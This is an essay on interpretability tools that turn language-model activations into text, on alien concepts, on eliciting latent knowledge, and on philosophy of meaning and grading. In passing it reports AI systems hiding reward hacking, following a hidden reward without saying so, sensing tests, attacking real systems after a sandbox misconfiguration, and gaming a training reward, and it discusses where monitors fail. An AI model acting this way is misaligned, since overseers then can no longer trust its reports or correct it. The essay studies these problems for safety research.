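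*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such tools, trained on Anthropic's Claude models. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The two are trained together to bring the reconstruction close to the original. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

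A good round trip doesn't prove that the English is true, because the two models could have developed a private code in which "rabbit" stood for something unrelated. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before rebuilding the activations. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the rebuilding relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

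The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. The researchers could tell because they had the passage. They found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby points in the text. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions kept improving.

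### Experiments that nobody can do on whales

Researchers can also change a network's activity and see what happens, which is like playback but with far more control. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The tool's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit a mouse instead, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activity. When the change was strong enough, the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts really succeeded and some of the lines were odd.

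That edit might simply have made Claude more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, Claude nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. But the effect was fragile and does not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

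A translation can sometimes be checked against behaviour that was deliberately trained into the model. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents investigating the model could discover this with the tool's help, even without access to the model's training data. But a tool trained on activity from a later stage of the model's processing named individual flaws without showing that the model represented them as flaws in the scoring system. An investigator with only that tool could have missed the explanation for the model's behaviour.

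Nobody can plant or look up what a model privately "believes", such as whether it suspects that it is being tested. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation and checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. They counted a transcript as suspicious if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen points in it mentioned a test. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions qualified, and both were about designing tests. More than 5% of transcripts were suspicious on 10 of 16 actual tests, and on seven of those 10, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. Making the questions more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

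These results show that the measure tends to move in the right direction, but not that a rate of 20% means Claude is suspicious 20% of the time. On a test of whether Claude would blackmail someone, the tool detected suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it, apparently because the 50 points often missed the short passage where Claude did so.

Another tool is easier to test in one respect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) evaluates an improved version by whether it reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Cairo probably has to represent Egypt to reach its answer, so a good tool should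 show "Egypt" even if the model never writes it. This test works only when people already know what the intermediate step should be.

### Why Anthropic doesn't rely on these tools yet

The need for such tools is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So people who monitor a model by reading what it writes may miss more of its thinking. AI systems have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the systems were representing at the time.

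Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The earlier results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest some reasons. A monitor has to be right about each conversation it checks, and nobody has a dependable way to tell which claims in a single description are true. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up, since a misconduct monitor that wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary sessions would produce 40,000 false alarms for every million of them.

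Missed cases are more dangerous, because a description that mentions no misconduct looks the same whether the tool missed something or there was nothing to find. Gaps are more likely in long transcripts, because the tool writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, which makes it impractical to run on every point of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its activity into words. For example, it may be unable to describe a hidden trigger for its own bad behaviour, even when other methods can detect the trigger.

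## Claims that use concepts humans do not have

A tool that turns an AI model's activity into English may use the wrong words, or English may have no right words for that activity. If a claim depends on a concept that people lack, graders don't know what the claim means, so they don't know what would count as evidence for or against it.

Nobody has shown that any AI system has concepts people could never learn. But a system's claims can be hard to check if it organises its information in unfamiliar terms, because someone has to translate those terms to answer even a simple question, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault.

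### New ideas, new concepts and alien concepts

A surprising claim may contain only familiar concepts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on scientific ideas that people are unlikely to think of but can understand and test once someone states them. If an AI system claimed that a common gut bacterium causes a form of deafness, doctors might be surprised, but they would know how to investigate.

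Other claims use a concept that people do not have but can learn. A doctor in 1900 would not have understood "an A1C of 6.5%", but a colleague with a modern textbook could have explained it in an afternoon.

An AI model may use concepts that its human interpreters do not have. People could acquire some of these with effort and a good explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define alien concepts as those that the model's computation depends on but that people could not acquire even with effort and a good explanation.

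Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either form or define the class of systems. They argue that much of the research that tries to explain neural networks to people would fail unless some version of the principle is true.

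Pierucci and colleagues consider the opposite possibility. They look for "xeno-representations", distinctions that a language model uses reliably and for which people have no adequate concept. A strange combination of familiar concepts doesn't qualify, since anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand "mermaid". In their example, affection, indifference and dislike lie between love and hate, but people have no idea what lies between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A neural network could represent love and the theorem as points in the same space, which would then contain a point halfway between them, but that point would matter only if the model used it for something.

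Researchers might be able to study a distinction that a model uses without understanding it. They could find where it occurs in the network, change it and measure how the model's behaviour changes. If the effects stayed stable while every attempt to describe the distinction in words failed, it would be a candidate for a concept humans do not have.

All the examples in *Xeno-Interpretability* are hypothetical so far, but the paper does offer a counting argument. A network with *N* possible internal states has 2ᴺ ways of dividing them into two groups, so even ten states allow 1,024 distinctions, and a real network allows far more than anyone could describe. But the same is true of a network filled with random numbers. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these distinctions mean nothing to the model, so the argument shows only that alien concepts are possible. Their stronger argument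 is that researchers mostly search networks for concepts they can already name, so it is no surprise that they keep finding familiar ones.

Even if researchers found a concept that people can never learn, it would be hard to prove this, because the concept would look the same as one that nobody has yet explained well.

### A factor called "gloobish"

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community where people have started dying younger. An AI system looks for the cause in medical records, weather data, traffic records and many other sources. It identifies a crucial factor and points to examples of it, including some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which doctors could name. But it might fit no human category, and then people would struggle even to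 work out what sort of thing it was.

Cappelen and Dever argue that outputs in ordinary English could have alien contents too. Philosophers have proposed that words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, social conventions and causal links to the world, among other things. AI systems may have no intentions and may be unable to take part in conventions, so something different may give their outputs meaning, and the same words could then have a different content. If a bank's system prints "Lucie is high risk" about a loan applicant, the sentence might not mean what it would mean if a bank manager wrote it. Cappelen and Dever present this as a possibility, and don't claim that current systems' outputs have alien contents.

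In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund thinks a word like the one for the mysterious factor would not be very alien, because it still describes things, as "damp" or "contagious" does. A more alien language might have nothing like names or descriptions, or have sentences that are neither true nor false. A grader could not sensibly mark such a sentence "correct" or "incorrect". Eklund also warns that a language can look more or less alien than it is. "Socrates Plato" looks alien, but in some language it could mean that Socrates is Plato. He also suggests, as speculation, that a familiar-looking English sentence from an AI system might have an unfamiliar structure because the system processes language differently.

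Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the whole question in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. But a grader can still read the bank's output as ordinary English and check whether Lucie is likely to miss her payments, just as people read the temperature from a thermometer that has no intentions. This works as long as the system's output depends on the same thing as the English words. If "high risk" tracks something else, the reading will be wrong for some applicants, whether or not the output has a meaning of its own.

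Cappelen and Dever consider how people could cope with alien contents. One way is to invent a word, such as "gloobish", to mean having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes. People could then talk about gloobish houses, but they couldn't recognise one without the light. To check the system, they would need to acquire the concept itself, and Cappelen and Dever doubt that this is always possible.

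Another way is to find the closest human concept. Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 houses are gloobish. The description "damp and near a main road" also fits 100 houses, and 90 of those are gloobish. If gloobish houses shorten lives, researchers who compared damp roadside houses with the rest would find most of the effect. But if families used the description to decide whether to move, ten would leave houses that aren't gloobish and ten would stay in houses that are. A grader who checked claims against the description would mark as wrong the system's correct verdicts on all 20 of those houses.

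People could also test the factor by its outcomes. If researchers picked residents at random to move out of gloobish houses, and those residents lived longer than the ones who weren't picked, the town would have good reason to act on the system's advice without knowing what "gloobish" means.

### The diamond in the vault

An honest answer to a question people understand may still require a translation they can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond.

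The system's predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow, and some might produce a good video only because someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the predictor would presumably have to represent the tampering in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge means extracting that information from the predictor.

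The obvious approach is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. People can grade its answers about simple scenes where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes they can't judge.

At least two very different reporters could do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond, works out whether a person would describe it as "on the pedestal" or "in a robber's pack", and answers accordingly. The human simulator instead uses the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

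The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In the third scene, the thief's method is too subtle for a person to detect from the actions or the video.

| What happens | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show an old picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

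People can grade the first two scenes, but both reporters give the same answers there. Their answers differ only in the third scene, where people would get the answer wrong. More training on scenes like the first two would therefore never show the developers which reporter they had built.

Graders' mistakes make the problem worse, because training would then favour a human simulator over a direct translator. If graders mislabel 50 of 10,000 scenes, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels by copying the mistakes, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,950.

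Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would still work if a more capable system learned to fool every camera. They looked for one by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where it would fail.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn a reward for answers that vary more with the predictor's activity without becoming more informative. Developers might offer this reward because a human simulator ignores most of that activity. But a reporter could use the activity as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the video would be 95% sure that the diamond was there, the reporter could say "no" in a random 5% of such cases. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's activity without revealing anything about which diamonds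 were missing.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose a question that uses only concepts humans have. Everybody knows what it means for a camera to show something false. The question is difficult because the predictor represents the scene differently from the way people do.

### A reading that makes every answer true

Even if developers could guarantee that their reporter translates the predictor's activity and never simulates a person, they would still have to make sure that it uses the right dictionary. If the graders' answers are the only guide, training will favour whichever dictionary makes the most of those answers true.

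Suppose the predictor has two internal features. Feature A is active when the diamond is on the pedestal, and feature B is active when the image of a diamond reaches the camera. The graders judge four scenes, and in the fourth, a thief has fooled them by faking the image that reaches the camera.

| Scene | Feature A | Feature B | Graders' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active | Active | Yes |
| 2 | Active | Active | Yes |
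| 3 | Inactive | Inactive | No |
| 4 | Inactive | Active | Yes |

If the reporter translates "the diamond is on the pedestal" as feature A, three of the graders' four answers are true. If it uses feature B, all four are true. All four are also true if it uses a meaningless definition, such as "the predictor is in exactly the state it was in during scene 1, 2 or 4". In the last two cases, the reporter would apply its dictionary correctly and still report that a stolen diamond was safe.

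Logicians describe a sentence as true or false under an interpretation, which is a choice of what its words stand for. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, so someone who can choose the interpretation freely can make almost any set of sentences true. A large network has a huge number of internal states from which to build an interpretation, so finding one that agrees with the graders is weak evidence that it is the right interpretation.

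Developers can rule out some bad dictionaries by preferring simple ones. This would rule out the list of states from scenes 1, 2 and 4, because the list grows with every new scene. It would not rule out feature B, because feature B is about as simple as feature A.

Tests of how the network uses its features can help too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say a pattern of activity represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the model uses the information, and inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong can mislead the model. An arbitrary list of states would probably fail these tests. Feature B would pass them as a representation of the camera image, and in ordinary scenes it also carries information about the diamond. Researchers could tell the features apart by covering the camera while the diamond is safely in place, which would switch off feature B but not feature A.

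People can run that experiment because they can put a diamond on a pedestal and know it is there. For "gloobish", nobody could set up a case where they knew the right answer without relying on the system.

### What researchers knew by 2026

When they published their report in December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. Researchers have since learned to extract some information from real models, but without the worst-case guarantee that Christiano's team wanted. For example, newer tools that turn a model's internal activity into text still produce false descriptions. These tools do avoid one incentive to simulate human graders, because they are trained to preserve information instead of matching human answers.

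Much of the recent evidence concerns whether models can tell that they are being tested. Pierucci and colleagues review experiments in which researchers could detect the difference between tested and not tested in a model's activity, though this difference was only loosely related to what the model wrote. They also describe a 2026 Anthropic investigation into a case where Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error let the models reach real computer systems, and they attacked some of those systems.

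One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making this evidence clearer did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic then revised its first account and warned against inferring what Claude "believed" from its written reasoning alone. An analysis of the models' internal activity found only weak evidence that some of their statements were more confident than their internal state.

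Investigators know exactly what it means for a computer system to be real or simulated, so this is not evidence of an alien concept, as Pierucci and colleagues point out. Yet even with the model's written reasoning and access to its internal activity, investigators could not determine what it had represented. Questions that use concepts investigators lack would presumably be harder to settle.

### Quine's rabbit

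Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem in translating human languages. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai." The linguist can repeat the word in other situations and see when speakers agree. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, so speakers would agree in the same situations whether "gavagai" meant "rabbit" or "attached rabbit parts".

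The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But the question assumes a translation of the word for "same". If that word means "belongs with", a speaker who thinks in rabbit parts would also say yes. The linguist can keep either reading by adjusting the translation of other words in this way. Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate, meaning that incompatible translations can fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and there is no further fact about which is right.

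This need not worry graders much. It makes no practical difference to a hunter whether a rabbit or a set of attached rabbit parts ran past. The difference between the two readings of the predictor's activity does matter, because under one of them the diamond is gone. Quine was concerned with choices that no evidence could settle, but graders more often face choices that evidence would settle if they could get it.

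### Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

Donald Davidson went further and argued that a completely untranslatable language makes no sense. His target in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) was the idea that different groups could have entirely different systems of concepts, or conceptual schemes. The argument has roughly six steps:

1. If two groups have entirely different schemes, neither can translate the other's language.
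2. A scheme must do one of two things with the world or with experience. It must either organise it or fit it.
3. People can only organise something that contains several things. They can organise the shirts and shoes in a closet, but not the closet itself. If a language sorts the same things as ours does, the two have enough in common for translation.
4. A scheme that fits all the possible evidence is simply one that is true. An entirely different scheme would therefore have to be true but untranslatable.
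5. People understand what it means for a sentence in another language to be true through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white." Every such statement includes a translation.
6. Nobody can therefore make sense of a scheme that is true but untranslatable.

Davidson also considered languages that people can translate only in part. He argued that an interpreter must start by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Otherwise, the interpreter couldn't connect their words to the world. When a sentence still seems odd, the interpreter can't clearly tell whether the speakers have different concepts or different opinions.

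Cappelen and Dever reply that an interpreter might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find no human category that matches how it sorts them. They also reply that the method might not apply to AI systems at all, because it works by attributing beliefs, desires or knowledge to the speaker, and AI systems might have none of these. They add that something similar might still work, since people build AI systems to serve human desires.

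Even if Davidson is right about completely untranslatable languages, a partial failure of translation can stop a grader from judging a claim. Suppose an AI system writes a 100-sentence report advising a town to demolish a street because its houses are gloobish. The grader understands 99 of the sentences, including every fact about the street's age, rents and drains, but not the one that says the houses are gloobish. If the recommendation depends on that sentence, the grader can't judge it.

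The principle of charity is also a poor tool for grading because it assumes that the speaker is mostly right, which is what the grader is supposed to find out. An interpreter who looked for the reading that made most of an AI system's claims true could easily end up with the wrong dictionary, as the reporter did with feature B.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn concepts from an AI system comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't have, and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

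The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. A candidate concept was a direction in the network's activity that separated the better lines from the worse. To test whether each concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose the stronger version's moves in other positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games, and kept only concepts that seemed new to people.

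The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and lines for those positions, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying than before, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. Each grandmaster saw only a few dozen positions, so the smallest gain was probably one more correct answer. If the lessons had taught them nothing and each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

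The results also provide little evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Schut and colleagues had discarded the concepts that the weaker network failed to learn, which probably included any that were truly alien. And the students were some of the best players in the world. If only a few people can learn a concept, everyone else has to trust their verdicts.

The researchers could measure success by counting how often the grandmasters chose the move AlphaZero preferred in each position. Nobody had to put the concept into words. The researchers could have tested "gloobish" the same way, by showing people examples and checking whether they could sort new houses as the system did.

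Agreement with the system shows only that the students have learned its concept, not that the concept is any good. In chess, AlphaZero's victories show that its preferences are usually worth copying. In the town, researchers could find out whether people live longer after leaving gloobish houses. But if an AI system taught people a new moral concept, they might learn to apply it exactly as the system does and still have no test, such as winning games, of whether the concept is right.

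## Whether a claim outside every human practice can be judged true

In Cappelen and Dever's imaginary town, people can pick out a gloobish house only by the AI system's red light. Suppose that nobody can find any other way in which gloobish houses differ from the rest. A grader who has to decide whether the light is right about a particular house may wonder whether there is anything to be right about. A philosopher could argue that there isn't, from three premises:

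1. A person can judge a claim only if being right about it differs from seeming to be right.
2. Only a shared practice can supply that difference.
3. Some claims by AI systems fall under no shared practice.

If all three premises are true, a grader who marks such a claim "correct" or "incorrect" hasn't judged anything. The first two draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, although scholars dispute whether he held the second.

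### Being right and seeming right

In §258 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary of a sensation and writing "S" whenever it occurs. The diarist can't define "S" in ordinary words, and nobody else could learn what it stands for. The only way to give it a meaning is to concentrate on the sensation while writing the sign. The next day the diarist feels something and writes "S" again.

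The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* considers two things the diarist might mean by "S". If "S" means whatever the diarist is feeling now, the diarist can't use it wrongly. If it means the same sensation as yesterday, something has to determine what counts as the same, and the diarist has only a present impression to go on. Wittgenstein concludes that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", which means we can't talk about correctness here.

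According to the encyclopedia, a better memory wouldn't help the diarist, because yesterday's ceremony may not have established any rule to remember. Many readers have instead taken the point to be about unreliable memory. Wittgenstein compares the diarist to someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that its reports are true. Asking the AI system ten times whether a house is gloobish would be much the same.

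The first premise, that a verdict must be capable of being wrong, is hard to reject. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* points out that *table* is a word and not a squiggle because some uses of it are clearly correct and others clearly incorrect. But a verdict can meet this requirement even if nobody is able to find out whether it is wrong.

### What other people add

In Wittgenstein's remarks on rules (§§185–242), which come before the diary example, a teacher trains a pupil to write a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that this continues the series in the same way. The examples they have worked through don't rule out the pupil's understanding of the rule.

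Saul Kripke made this into a more general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Verheggen summarises the main example in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person had done before fits both operations.

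Kripke argued that no fact about a person settles whether they meant addition or some other function. He found in Wittgenstein a way to accept this conclusion, which was to look instead at when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. They are entitled to say so when the person's answers pass the community's tests for adding. The second premise follows, because someone with no community has no tests to pass.

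Most early commentators rejected this as a reading of Wittgenstein. Verheggen reports that they accused Kripke of neglecting the remarks immediately after the paradox, where Wittgenstein calls it a misunderstanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the diary passage would be superfluous if Kripke were right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, Kripke had warned that Wittgenstein "would not himself approve" many of Kripke's formulations. Martin Kusch defends the community account in *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006). Many other philosophers have worked on the sceptic's problem regardless of whether it was Wittgenstein's or Kripke's.

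The second premise is too strong, whatever Wittgenstein thought. Someone who grew up alone on an island might cut a notch in a stick for every high tide. If they slept through one, they would have the wrong number of notches, even with nobody there to say so. On the encyclopedia's reading, Wittgenstein's argument allows for this, because it requires only that other people *could* learn the system. Specialists disagree about this. Norman Malcolm holds that language needs an actual community, while Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker deny it. If it is enough that other people could learn the system, an AI system's term isn't meaningless just because nobody has learned it yet.

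Agreement isn't enough to make a verdict right, either. Wright (1984) recalls having argued that, on objective meaning, the community "ultimately fares no better than the would-be private linguist". If whatever seemed right to everybody were right, the whole community would be in the diarist's position. Practices that work well avoid this by giving their members a standard that they could all fail to meet at once. The laboratories whose model of A1C analyser read too high would have been just as wrong if every laboratory had bought it.

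A standard can also start with an instrument. Wittgenstein later supposes that whenever the diarist writes "S", a gauge shows that the diarist's blood pressure has risen. The diarist can now use the sensation to predict the gauge's reading, and the prediction can be wrong. It no longer matters whether the sensation was "really" the same each time. For all anyone can tell, "S" just means that blood pressure is rising.

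### Signals that only machines use

It is not obvious that any AI claim falls outside every human practice, because a language model that writes in English uses words that already have a practice behind them. Koch (2025) argues in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that models can use names and words for kinds of things with their usual reference. Koch relies on a different part of Kripke's work, the idea that a name refers to something because a causal chain links its users to that thing. If Koch is right, a model's sentence that uses the word "tigers" is about tigers, and zoologists can check it. Koch is answering Green, who prefers an account based on the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin.

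Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that only the human who receives an AI system's output enforces standards of correctness, however capable the system is. The system makes no commitments and can't be held responsible for what it outputs. On this view, an output that no person could ever take up would not count as a claim. This is a reasonable view of who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the diagnosis is wrong, because whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on who enforces the standards.

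AI systems may also develop practices of their own. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) describes two AI agents that communicate in signals people can't interpret. It argues that the signals still meet Wittgenstein's demand for a public test, because each agent has a partner and both lose reward when they misunderstand each other. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that started with no language and came to use a particular signal consistently for their own state. It leaves open whether these agents follow a rule or only behave as if they did.

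If these arguments are right, a claim can fall outside every human practice and still belong to a non-human one. But the experimenters chose the task and the rewards, so they can usually tell whether a signal worked. The reward also tests a signal only as far as it affects the task, so two agents would never discover a shared mistake that had no effect on their reward.

### Truths that nobody could know

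A realist rejects the second premise, believing that a claim can be true even if nobody could ever tell. Michael Dummett challenged this view with the example of Jones, a man who dies without ever being in danger. A realist may say that Jones either would or wouldn't have acted bravely in danger, so the statement "Jones was brave" is true or false. Dummett asked what could make it true if nothing Jones ever did bears on whether he was brave.

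Dummett later turned this into an argument about understanding. People learn words on occasions when they can tell whether the words apply, and they show that they understand a statement by how they use it. According to Dummett, nobody could show in this way that they understand what it would be for a statement to be true if nobody could ever tell that it was. He concluded that people have no right to assume every statement is either true or false, though he did not claim that some statements are neither.

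Realists can reply that people don't have to demonstrate their understanding one sentence at a time. No evidence survives of whether a certain oak had an even number of leaves at noon on 1 June 1400, but anyone who can count leaves and tell even from odd knows what would make the statement that it did true. This reply is convincing for the oak. It is weaker for Jones, since there may be no fact about what he would have done, and it doesn't help with "gloobish", a word nobody has shown they understand in any sentence.

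Someone who sides with Dummett might hold that every truth is at least knowable. A short proof makes this difficult. The logician Alonzo Church sent it to Frederic Fitch as an anonymous referee in 1945, and Fitch published a version in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets it out in symbols. In words, with *p* standing for the statement about the oak, it goes like this:

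1. Suppose that every truth could be known by someone at some time.
2. Suppose also that *p* is true but nobody ever knows it. Then "*p*, and nobody ever knows that *p*" is a truth too.
3. By step 1, someone could know this longer truth.
4. That person would know both halves of it. They would know that *p*, and they would know that nobody ever knows that *p*.
5. Nobody can know something false. So if they know the second half, nobody ever knows that *p*, which contradicts their knowing the first half.
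6. The longer truth therefore can't be known. If every truth can be known, there are no truths like the one in step 2, and every truth is in fact known.

The same steps work if "someone" means "some human". Since there are surely truths that no human will ever know, there are also truths that no human could know.

Intuitionists don't accept this, because in their logic ruling out that a statement is false doesn't establish that it is true. From step 6 they can conclude that there are no unknown truths, but not that every truth is known. Dummett eventually adopted this answer. But it still implies that if nobody ever knows that the oak had an even number of leaves, then it didn't, and that if nobody ever knows that the number was odd, then it wasn't. Intuitionists avoid the contradiction by restating what it means for a question to stay undecided, but critics such as Jonathan Kvanvig see no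 good reason to accept the restatement.

Fitch's proof gives the realist limited support. The unknowable truth in step 2 is about leaves and ignorance, which everyone understands. The proof provides no reason to think that a sentence nobody understands is true or false.

### How a question comes to have an answer

In *Language, Truth, and Reason* (1982), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that many sentences can be true or false only within a style of reasoning that people have developed, such as mathematical proof, laboratory experiment or statistics. The style doesn't determine which of these sentences are true, and everyday remarks about the weather can be true or false without one.

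Hacking discussed the tradition of the Renaissance physician Paracelsus, in which mercury was a remedy for syphilis because the planet Mercury was the sign of the marketplace, where people caught the disease. Doctors can test whether mercury helps, but a modern reader can't call it true or false that Mercury "signs" the marketplace, because people no longer reason in the way that gave those words their use.

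In early statistics the opposite happened, and people gained a question they hadn't had before. In 1662 John Graunt, a London haberdasher, published a study of the city's lists of deaths. The lists gave causes but not ages, so Graunt used the causes to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before they were six, leaving 64 alive. He largely guessed how many were still alive at later ages: 40 at 16, 25 at 26, 16 at 36, 10 at 46, 6 at 56, 3 at 66 and 1 at 76.

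In 1669 Lodewijk Huygens used these figures to work out how long a newborn could expect to live. If the 36 who died before the age of six lived three years on average, the next 24 lived 11, the next 15 lived 21, and so on, the 100 children lived 1,822 years between them, or 18.2 years each. His brother Christiaan, the physicist, pointed out that a newborn had only an even chance of living past about 11. Both were right, because Lodewijk had calculated the mean and Christiaan the median. Until then nobody had needed to say whether "how long a child can expect to live" meant the mean or the median.

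The figures were still mostly guesswork. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley published a table based on records from Breslau, now Wrocław, that did include ages. Other people could recalculate it, and anyone who sold annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year for life, could lose money by relying on a bad table. In about thirty years, people had gained clear definitions, suitable records and a financial reason to get the figures right. Londoners had always lived for some number of years, but people had lacked a definite question about those years. Hacking's wording can wrongly suggest that the truth itself was new.

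When Galileo reported four moons around Jupiter in 1610, his critics understood the claim because they knew what it meant for one body to circle another, but they didn't trust the telescope. Anyone could check what it showed of a distant building by walking there, but that didn't prove that it worked on the sky. When Galileo took one to Bologna that April, several of his hosts' guests couldn't see the moons. Later that year, Johannes Kepler borrowed a telescope and had his companions separately draw what they saw before comparing the drawings. Because the drawings could have disagreed, their agreement was some evidence that the moons were real.

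Some practices do not give their members such chances to be wrong. Astrologers had technical terms, training and agreed procedures, and could tell when a colleague had broken the rules for drawing up a horoscope. But they could not tell from this whether the client would marry in the spring.

### Rules in situations nobody foresaw

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) apply Wittgenstein's remarks on rules to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They argue that the words of an instruction never fully specify what it requires. People mostly carry out instructions in similar ways because they share training, social groups and a culture. An AI system told to store oranges as efficiently as possible might squash them. Its developers could forbid squashing, but they couldn't list every exception, and people would interpret the list differently.

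One proposal is to train AI systems on examples of people carrying out instructions in many settings, and on information about who those people are. Trainers could also tell a system whether it had done well without explaining why, or developers could build different systems for different groups of users.

These suggestions are sensible, but Kripke's sceptic could raise the same difficulty again. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and nothing guarantees that a trained network will treat new cases as people would. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya suggest that no alignment problem arises when a machine forms its own rules from the examples. That seems wrong, since the reporter in the diamond example could match people's judgments on every scene they graded and still report that a stolen diamond was safe.

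Fenoglio instead uses Wittgenstein to argue that alignment consists of constraints that people build into their own institutions, because an AI system is in no position to share their goals. Both approaches rely on people who can tell a good result from a bad one.

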